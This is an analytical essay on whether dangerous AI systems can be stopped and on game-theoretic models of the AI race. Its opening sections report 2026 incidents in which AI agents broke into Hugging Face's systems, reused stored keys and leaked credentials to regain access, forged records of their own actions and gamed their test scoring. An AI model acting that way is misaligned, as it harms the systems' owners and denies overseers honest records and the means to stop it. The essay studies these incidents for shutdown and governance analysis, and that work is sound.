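Second Thoughts wrote in 2023 that to stop GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model, engineers would have to switch off ChatGPT, several services for software developers, the versions that Microsoft ran separately, and experimental copies that perhaps nobody had listed. Sourbut adds that engineers design online services to keep working when individual machines fail or someone unplugs them.

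OpenAI had an easier task in July 2026. An unreleased research model had driven most of the attack, and only a small number of employees used it. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July it found and stopped another copy. Finding the last known copy therefore took nine days from the discovery of the agents' involvement, even though the model had never left the company.

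A system can also come back by accident. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because users had manipulated it into posting offensive messages. A week later, Microsoft put it back online by mistake during testing. At OpenAI, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them on 19 July to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed the keys and code.

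Companies now sell products for stopping AI agents. Scribner describes the Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, which can stop a single request, an agent or a customer's whole account by blocking the credentials the agents need. But an operator can normally revoke only credentials it controls, and OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face users' login details on the internet and used those.

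OpenAI also wants severe alarms to trigger a shutdown automatically. An employee's hesitation could then no longer delay the shutdown, but somebody still has to decide how serious an alarm must be to trigger it. If the threshold is low, the system will keep interrupting legitimate work, as OpenAI warns that the safeguards on its new Astra model may do. Complaints from customers then give the company a reason to raise the threshold.

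### What the companies halted in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to check their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table shows the main pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

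| What stopped | For how long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model that drove the attack | From late July, with strict conditions for any restart | OpenAI's commercial models |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Work on products and some other research |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
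| Anthropic's hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly in-house and longer at outside testers, with both running again by 31 August | Anthropic's commercial models |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, with some tasks still on hold on 31 August | Lower-risk training |

Both companies slowed down, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). They mostly paused tests and training, which bring in no revenue directly, and kept selling their existing models. One of these was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack while running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had a respectable reason to keep selling it, because the company believes that the safeguards on its commercial models would have prevented the attack. The summer of 2026 is still a weak test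 of whether a company would give up a valuable product, because the model that most needed stopping was also one of the least expensive to stop.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a stronger case, because that model had not attacked anyone. On 7 August the company delayed Astra's release after early evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. The policy required a slowdown at that point. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Anthropic had also acted before any public incident. In February it discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its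 training tasks for about a month.

These cases suggest that companies sometimes act before something terrible happens. OpenAI had decided in advance what evidence would require a slowdown, so nobody had to argue in August about whether the evidence was serious enough. But the company also decided for itself when to resume. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and announced that the company would release the model soon. This decision had some support from simulations based on the ExploitGym test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

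### A danger that is both plain and stoppable

The earlier reply is probably right that many people will want to stop once the danger is plain. Employees would believe the alarm, executives would have an excuse to act, and customers would put up with the disruption. The 53% calculation above assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, but an obvious danger would make most of the steps easier at the same time.

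The people in charge must also accept the danger early enough to stop every copy before stopping becomes impossible. At OpenAI, they accepted it around 20 July and needed another nine days to stop every copy. The delay was not disastrous, partly because the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. A system trying to keep itself running could have done a lot in nine days. The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of its machines.

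Better tools and regular practice can shorten *d*, but *a* and *b* are harder to control. Agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the records it evaluated. A more capable system might hide its behaviour better, making *a* later, and spread faster, making *b* earlier. More people might also depend on it.

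A disaster caused by one system could still persuade people to stop the next one while they can. The disaster would have to be large enough to convince them but small enough to leave them in control, and they would have to believe the next system was dangerous in the same way. Developers would have a strong incentive to say they had fixed the fault, and sometimes they would be right. Fear of rivals can also make people less willing to stop.

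Second Thoughts therefore proposes settling the criteria in advance and giving the decision to an independent body, probably part of a government. The model for this body is the range safety officer at a rocket launch, who can destroy a failing rocket without worrying about what it cost. Even such a body could act only within one country.

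## Which game the AI race is

Whether a country's rivals would stop if it shut down its AI projects depends partly on which of the games described earlier they are playing. Which game it is depends largely on how likely racing is to end in catastrophe for everyone. A state that lost control of a superintelligence would suffer along with its rivals, whereas an extra warhead mainly endangers the other side.

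### One race, three games

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each decide whether to race towards more capable AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each gets 2. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If either side's racing causes a catastrophe, both get −50. These numbers are made up, and joint restraint carries no risk in this example.

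If racing has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, racing alone has an average payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7. The table repeats this calculation for each outcome under three assumptions about the risk. The payoffs shown are A's, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | A races alone | Both hold back | Both race | A holds back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
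| 5% | 5% | 7.0 | 5.0 | −0.6 | −2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 10% | 4.0 | 5.0 | −3.2 | −5.0 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 12% | 7.0 | 5.0 | −4.2 | −2.5 | Chicken |

When the risk is 5% throughout, A does better by racing whether B holds back (7 against 5) or races (−0.6 against −2.5). When it is 10% throughout, racing alone is worth only 4 to A, less than the 5 it gets if both hold back, so A would hold back if B did but would still race if B raced. In the chicken case, a second racer more than doubles the risk, perhaps because each side skips safety tests to keep up with the other. A then wants to race if B holds back and to hold back if B races.

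If *r* is the chance of catastrophe when one side races, racing against a restrained rival is worth 10(1 − *r*) − 50*r*, or 10 − 60*r*. This equals 5, the value of joint restraint, when *r* is 5/60, or about 8.3%. Above that threshold, restraint is the best reply to restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. In general, the threshold is the value of leading minus the value of joint restraint, divided by the value of leading minus the value of catastrophe. If leading were worth 7 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 3.5%.

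A higher risk does not necessarily make it sensible to hold back alone. If one racer is as dangerous as two, then once B is racing, A faces the same chance of catastrophe whether or not it races too, so the −50 does not affect its choice. Racing then gives A a chance of getting 2 instead of 0. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that even an enormous shared danger will not slow a race that is already under way.

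That conclusion depends on the second racer adding little danger. If one racer alone brings a 5% risk, A does better to hold back against a racing B once the risk with both racing passes about 8.7%. If one racer brings a 10% risk and two bring 15%, A should hold back whatever B does. Nobody knows how much danger a second racer adds. It may be very little if the outcome depends entirely on the first superintelligence, or a lot if competition makes both sides careless.

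### Models of rival states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result for two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. The model assumes that exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of *F*, while the other adopts it later and receives a smaller payoff, *S*. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one with less attention to safety.

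If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both face a harm *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*), where *F* is the value of coming first and *S* the value of coming second. If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma; if it is smaller, they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if *F* is 100, *S* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so joint restraint is stable only if *c* is above 12.

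Abraham and colleagues consider chicken generally unrealistic for AGI, because in their model it would require an odd condition, such as the slower country being more likely to win. But this assumes that the loss, *c*, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and they list a higher joint risk among the possible extensions. Their payoffs also produce chicken if the gain is 12 and the loss is 5 when one country accelerates and 20 when both do. A country then does better by accelerating if its rival holds back, since it gains 12 and loses 5. If its rival is already accelerating, it does better by holding back, since joining would gain it 12 but add 15 to its loss.

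They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns from better AI in the meantime. Restraint can then last even in a prisoner's dilemma, if each country threatens to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. Suppose the gain is still 12 and *c* is 5. In each round without AGI, a country earns 3 if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate and 6 if it accelerates alone. By their formula, the threat works if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round but fails if the chance is 50%. So an agreement may become harder to keep as AGI appears to get closer. The threat also requires each country to notice when the other accelerates. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a different model to risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

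In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. They drop the assumption that the rivals are equal and use four variables.

| Variable | Meaning | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | How far one state is ahead | A wide gap makes the leader readier to pause and the laggard more tempted to race |
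| Winner's advantage | How much worse it is to lose than to win, from 0 to 1 | A large advantage favours racing |
| Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence | The harm to both states, where a safe win is worth 1 | A high cost favours pausing |
| Uncertainty | How unsure states are that superintelligence is possible and what it would take | More uncertainty generally favours pausing |

In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. If the two states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on their scale), their formulas imply that both states race when the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. Someone who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction would probably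 put the ratio well above 1.6.

These boundaries depend heavily on the assumptions. Either doubling the uncertainty or reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the 1.6 boundary to about 0.8. Reducing the risk from racing from 15% to 5% raises it to 2.9.

If the gap is so wide that the leader would win 95% of the time when both states behave alike, the leader has nothing to gain by cutting corners, so it pauses whatever the laggard does. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19% by racing while the leader pauses. It races unless the catastrophe is at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". Reassurance from the leader would not help, because the laggard already expects the leader to pause.

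The "pause" in the model is also closer to slow, careful development than to a lasting ban, because when both states pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely. A lasting ban might be worth less to a state that expects to win.

Roussel and colleagues think the space for a moratorium is limited at present but growing, because governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration signed by 28 countries later that year, and the new government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but a government can sign a declaration about AI risk and still prefer leading the race over joint restraint. The American government titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence.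 This is a reason to look closely at how they read the trend, though it does not affect the mathematics.

### Does racing pay whatever the other side does?

Many people who call AI an arms race have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, represent this view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They reject the view, partly because winning might not allow a state to dominate the losers. They think racing may be warranted if the rival is certain to race, but they find that assumption implausible and point out that a state's choices affect what its rival does.

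*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses a formula to argue that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus *ψ* times its rival's, where *ψ* measures how intense the rivalry is. If safety work slows progress, a country that does more of it alone becomes less secure, so both countries do as little as they can.

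The formula contains no term for a catastrophe, so no level of danger could make a country in the model hold back. It also does not always produce a prisoner's dilemma. If the countries stay level, each one's security is its capability multiplied by (1 − *ψ*), so there is no dilemma when *ψ* is below 1, because both would rather race together than hold back together. Catalini and colleagues justify leaving catastrophe out by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that people did not intend, is a prospective one. This may well describe how governments think, but it does not show that they are right.

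Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, also finds it plausible that racing is the better choice whatever others do. If others hold back, the racer may capture a whole market, and if they race, a company that holds back may disappear. Dasdan accepts that a likely winner might prefer everyone racing to everyone holding back, but replies that a catastrophe would hit the winner too, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that others may copy or steal the winning technology. These replies work only if the racers take the danger into account, and Dasdan considers this the weaker part of the argument.

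In a 2023 Time article, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, disputed the comparison with an arms race. One side can hope to win an ordinary arms race, she wrote, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared the AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting, reasoning that although the ice may break, they would sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go for it anyway.

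The person on the ice faces something close to a stag hunt and runs mainly because of what Bob might do. Grace adds that the right choice depends on how much safety a slower pace buys, how bad it is to come second, how much each extra runner adds to the danger and how others respond. She does not estimate any of these. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she claims only that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish racer.

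*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, calculates how high the risk of doom must be before each side does better by holding back when the other does too. It treats joint restraint as the status quo, worth 0, so the threshold depends only on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. A commenter objects that winning might be as good as doom is bad, since the winner could shape the whole future.

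*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* responds to a post by Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot stop the race unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". According to Ash, a side that holds back while its rival secretly builds a well-behaved superintelligence has lost for good and cannot retaliate. The essay replies that the threshold does not depend on how bad losing is. This is correct, and it also holds in the example above, where the 8.3% does not depend on the value of being left behind.

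Ash's fear still matters, because it affects how much A must trust B before holding back. With a 10% risk in the example above, A should hold back if it is at least 64% sure that B will. If being left behind is worth −20 instead of 0, A needs to be 95% sure. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, but governments are rarely that sure a rival will keep its promises. A greater danger lowers the threshold. At a 20% risk, with being left behind worth 0 again, A needs to be only 19% sure.

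Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons against it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race is likely to provoke a war or end in loss of control. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. This is a good answer to people who describe the prize as enormous and the danger as small, but it is less convincing against someone who expects AI to bring a moderate advantage and a moderate risk.

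### When the sides disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risk. They and Roussel and colleagues both list differing beliefs among the things their models leave out. In practice, differing beliefs may be one of the main obstacles to restraint. Suppose A believes that racing carries a 5% risk and B believes that it carries 10%. They want the same things, but A thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and B thinks it is in a stag hunt. A therefore races. B knows A's estimate and expects this, so B races too, because by its own estimate it gets −3.2 by racing and −5 by holding back. Both would have preferred joint restraint, which is worth 5 to each.

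An estimate of 7% on one side and 9% on the other would have the same effect. Nobody can measure the risk of losing control of a superintelligence to within two percentage points, and experts differ by far more than that. In the survey of more than 550 AI researchers that Grace described in Time, nearly half saw at least a 10% chance that AI at the level of human experts or beyond would have extremely bad effects. The survey asked about building such AI at all, not about racing to build it, so its percentages do not translate directly into the example. Company leaders are also hard to place. According to the forum essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have given figures of 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is "not zero".

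Since this is a disagreement about facts, better evidence could in principle settle it. But rivals have reasons to distrust each other's estimates. A country in the lead would like the others to slow down, so they may suspect it of exaggerating the danger. A company raising money has a reason to play the danger down.

Rivals that agree about the risk may still race if they do not know that they agree. Suppose that A and B both put the risk at 10%, but B thinks there is a 40% chance that A's estimate is below 8.3%, which is low enough for A to race. B can then be at most 60% sure that A will hold back, and it would need to be 64% sure to hold back itself. So B races, and A may race for the same reason. Abraham and colleagues therefore expect countries to keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger and knows that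 the other knows it too.

### Whose payoffs count

So far each side has had a single set of payoffs, but the people who decide whether to race may want different things from the people who bear the risk. Grace observes that most of the public may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who hope for fame and fortune may care a lot. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party also has to think about the next election, which may be less than four years away.

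The threshold formula shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose that for a company's founder, leading is worth 10 but joint restraint only 1, because restraint would end the chance to make history. If a catastrophe is still worth −50, the founder will race against a restrained rival until the risk reaches 15%. For an ordinary citizen, leading might be worth 6 and joint restraint 5, since they would get most of the benefits of AI whichever company came first. The citizen would want the company to hold back at any risk above 1.8%.

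A founder may also have personal reasons to hurry. A commenter under the forum essay notes that for someone in power, building superintelligence quickly could determine whether they die of old age or live almost indefinitely. A founder who believed this might accept a risk that younger people, or people who care more about their grandchildren, would refuse. Better evidence about the danger would not settle this conflict, because both sides could agree that the risk is 5% and still disagree about whether to take it.

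## How competition reduces caution

The payoff tables above treat racing as a single choice with a fixed risk. In practice, a developer also decides how many safety tests to skip and how soon to put a system into use, and its rivals' progress can affect both decisions. Several formal models show how competition could make developers less careful even though a disaster would hurt all of them. The prospect of a worse disaster makes the rivals more careful in some of these models but not in others.

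### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

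Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much the team minds a rival winning. At enmity 0 the team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *d* to the laggard, since that is the chance that its own AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − *d* is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*,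 or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth about 0.3 to the laggard, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.25, so the laggard would overtake. At enmity 1, the laggard gets nothing from the leader's success and would drop every precaution to win. The leader must then cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead, which raises the risk to 80%. In both cases the danger comes from the leader's own AI, although the leader would rather be careful.

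The teams in this model are more careful when a disaster would be worse, because that lowers their enmity. Enmity is the difference between winning and losing divided by the difference between winning and disaster. With the illustrative payoffs used earlier (10 for winning, 0 for losing and −50 for disaster), enmity is 10/60, or about 0.17, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. With the same lead, the risk reaches 80% only if the teams think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

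Armstrong and colleagues also examine how the risk depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table applies their formulas at enmity 1. In all but the last two columns, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams equals what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. In the last two, the gap is twice that gain, so skill matters twice as much.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Two teams, skill matters more | Five teams, skill matters more |
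|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. But adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

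More surprisingly, information about capability can make teams less cautious. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, may already be ahead, and cutting safety would then only endanger a victory it would have had anyway. If teams know they are close, each can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that everyone is safest when no team knows any team's capability, although at low enmity it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

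The model's weakest assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so a higher score only makes winning more likely. How much more likely depends on what they call decisiveness. By their formula, a score lead of 0.2 gives a team a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77% at 6 and 98% at 20. If luck matters a lot, a team gains little by cutting corners, so it keeps more of its precautions.

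Luck also affects whether sharing information makes a race more dangerous. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, letting rivals see each other's capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer because the benefit of learning that one side is far ahead outweighs the danger of learning that the race is close. They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. That arguably describes much of current AI development, so openness may still be more dangerous than secrecy there.

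Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side's precautions protect it less, because the other side may cause the disaster anyway. Both sides then take fewer precautions, and the race becomes more dangerous.

### When safer technology raises the risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot wait until they understand the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that can wait. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has the same chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance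 of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster. At level 3 the technology is completely safe.

Research that makes the most powerful version safer can increase the total danger. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3, a state has a 25% chance of learning more in each period, and each attempt to deploy the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. The leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1.

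Suppose that deploying the most powerful version carries a 21% risk of disaster per attempt. Both states then wait, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. The chance of a disaster before the race ends is about 4%. If safety research reduces the risk per attempt to 16%, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they have, and the total chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Even if research reduced the risk per attempt to just above 5%, the total would be about 5%, still higher than the 4% without the research.

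Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. They do not conclude that safety research is harmful. Once the technology is safe enough that both states would deploy the most powerful version anyway, further improvements always reduce the total risk. States reach that point sooner when the enmity between them is greater. The danger is partial progress, which leads cautious rivals to deploy while each deployment still carries a considerable risk.

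The model also shows why close rivals can be dangerous. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard does not deploy while it is behind. Once it catches up, both sides have a good chance of winning and both deploy before the technology is completely safe, so the total risk rises.

When enmity is high, the total risk can instead fall as the laggard catches up. A laggard that is behind but has a reasonable chance of winning deploys its immature technology at once, because it expects to lose if it waits. The leader may then deploy early as well, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A laggard that has caught up can get the same performance from a version it understands better. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises the paper as identifying particular dangers from closely matched competitors, which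 omits the high-enmity case.

If the states care little enough about who wins, neither deploys early. Suppose both are at knowledge level 2 and plan to wait, so each has an even chance of losing the race. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and losing the race counts as a loss of *e*, their enmity, then each state's expected loss from waiting is *e*/2. A state that deploys the weaker version has some chance *p* of ending the race immediately, which reduces this expected loss by *p* × *e*/2, but it also takes on a risk of disaster. When *p* is one in eight and the risk is 1%, deploying early is worthwhile only if *e* is above 0.16. A technology race can therefore be quite safe even without an agreement between the sides.

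Stafford and colleagues assume that knowledge eventually makes the technology completely safe, but their main results barely change when they drop this assumption. They also assume, more doubtfully, that knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the rivals do, and that it makes the technology safer as well as more powerful. A company in a hurry could move staff and chips from safety research to building more capable models. Its systems would then become more powerful while it waited, but it might not understand them any better.

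### A disaster that cancels out

The cancellation effect described earlier, in which a shared danger does not slow a race, comes from Tan's model of two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost and either wins a prize if its system works or causes a disaster that harms both sides equally if it fails.

Suppose that the system has a 90% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each side 100. Deploying it costs 1, and if it works, the side that deploys first gets a prize worth 5. That side can expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 − 1 = −6.5. The side that follows gets no prize but still faces the disaster, so it can expect −0.1 × 100 = −10. Each would rather lead than follow, although both would get 0 if neither deployed.

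The expected loss from the disaster, 0.1 × 100 = 10, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a rival compares them. The difference between the payoffs is the chance of success times the prize, minus the cost. A rival therefore deploys once the prize is worth more than 1/0.9, or about 1.1, however bad the disaster would be. If the disaster caused a loss of 1,000, leading would be worth −96.5 and following −100, so leading would still be better by 3.5.

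The next table shows the smallest prize at which each kind of decision-maker would deploy. The planner adds up both sides' payoffs, so it counts the disaster twice.

| Who decides | Disaster costs each side 100 | Disaster costs each side 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival that fears coming second | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A developer with no rival | 12.2 | 112.2 |
| A planner acting for both sides | 23.3 | 223.3 |

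Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region", in which rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. In the example it runs from 1.1 to 12.2, or to 112.2 if the disaster is ten times worse. Rivals still don't wait when the disaster is worse, so they deploy at an expected loss in more cases.

The cancellation works only if the chance of disaster is the same whoever deploys. If each side thinks its own system is safer, the risk of disaster affects its decision again, but as a reason to deploy first. Suppose a company gives its own system a 90% chance of working and its rival's an 89% chance. Deploying first then appears to reduce the expected loss from a disaster by 1% of 100, or 1, which is enough to cover the whole cost of deployment. The company would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and cites the leaders of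 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified competing partly by their own approach to safety. One of them could be right, but each company has a reason to hurry if it merely believes it is slightly more careful than the others.

### The comparison with a nuclear standoff

Tan contrasts this race with mutual nuclear deterrence. A state that strikes first might destroy the enemy's weapons and win, or fail and suffer retaliation. If it waits, it survives, because the other side is deterred too. The harm from war therefore counts only against striking. With the same illustrative numbers, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is above 12.2, or above 112.2 if war would be ten times as harmful. If the enemy has a secure second strike, so that the attack has only a 10% chance of success, the prize must be above 910 even at the lower level of harm.

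The figure of 12.2 also applies to an AI developer with no rival, because when second place is worth nothing, Tan's formula for a nuclear first strike is identical to the formula for a developer that has to worry only about its own system. The contrast between nuclear weapons and AI therefore comes entirely from what each side expects the other to do. Tan assumes that a nuclear rival will not strike if left alone, and that an AI rival will deploy.

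One good reason to treat AI differently from nuclear weapons is that a nuclear attacker can expect retaliation, while the loser of an AI race might be unable to punish the winner. But a nuclear state that expected an attack at any moment would also have a reason to strike first, as in the race to rearm that Schelling describes. And if an AI developer had some reason to think its rival would wait, it would compare deploying with the chance that nobody deploys. A larger potential disaster would then give it more reason to wait.

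### Whether waiting lowers the risk

Tan's paper assumes that the chance of success rises with time spent on safety research. That chance still cancels out when leading is compared with following, because the comparison is made at the same moment and the chance is the same in both cases. In that comparison, waiting only means that the other side deploys the same system.

Suppose instead that waiting for one period raises the chance of success from 90% to 95%, provided that the rival also waits. Both sides then deploy in the next period. Each has an even chance of leading whether both deploy now or both wait. With a prize of 5, a cost of 1 and a loss of 100 from a disaster, A's average payoffs are as follows.

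| | B waits | B deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | −3.1 | −10 |
| A deploys now | −6.5 | −8.3 |

This is a stag hunt. A does better to wait if it is at least 34% sure that B will wait too. If the loss from the disaster is 1,000, A needs to be only about 3.5% sure, because one period of safety research then prevents a much larger expected loss. The size of the disaster no longer cancels out, and a larger disaster strengthens the case for waiting.

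Tan can reply that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is about to deploy. Tan gives the same explanation for why the result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, who found that a large enough danger makes joint restraint stable. The reply is fair for a developer that is certain about its rival, but developers rarely know that a rival will deploy this month and not next year. In the example, even a small chance that the rival will delay can justify waiting. Tan's result is therefore best read as describing the last days of a very close race, when neither side expects the other to hold back and no time is left for useful safety work.

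### Small disasters and changed incentives

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would have little effect by itself, though people often hope that one would frighten everyone into slowing down. If it convinces the rivals that a full disaster would be worse than they thought, the change cancels out. If each side also believes that it is the more careful one, the small disaster gives it another reason to win the race.

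A small disaster might also convince the rivals that their systems are less likely to work. In the example, if they lowered their estimate of the chance of success from 90% to 50%, they would deploy once the prize was above 2 instead of 1.1. That is still far too early, since a developer with no rival would wait for a prize of 102 at those odds. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after the Hugging Face attack show that a much smaller incident can slow some work for weeks. Tan's concern is the decision to deploy when coming second means losing everything, so the pauses do not contradict Tan.

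Tan thinks a small disaster would help if it led governments to change the incentives, and proposes two ways to do this. One is a liability that falls only on the side that deploys, so that it does not cancel out. A developer would have to deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice the cost a disaster would impose on each side, or 200 in the example, to make a rival wait as long as the planner would. Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still help.

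The figure of 200 seems too high for the scheme Tan describes. The formula assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if its system fails, which happens 10% of the time, but in Tan's scheme the developer loses it whenever it deploys without a certificate. A certain loss of 20 is the same expected loss as a 10% chance of losing 200, so a deposit of 20 should be enough to deter uncertified deployment. Even 20 may be an enormous sum, though, if 100 stands for a global disaster. Certificates would also have to be reliable, since a developer that got one for an unsafe system would lose nothing.

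The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a treaty that gives the losing side part of the winner's gains. If the losing side gets half, leading brings no advantage and neither side has a reason to hurry. But the share has to be nearly that large. In the example, a 25% share raises the point at which rivals deploy only from 1.1 to 2.2, while matching the planner's 23.3 requires a share of about 48%. The losing side would also have to trust the winner to hand over the share, even though the winner would be powerful enough to refuse.

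### What companies have written about their rivals

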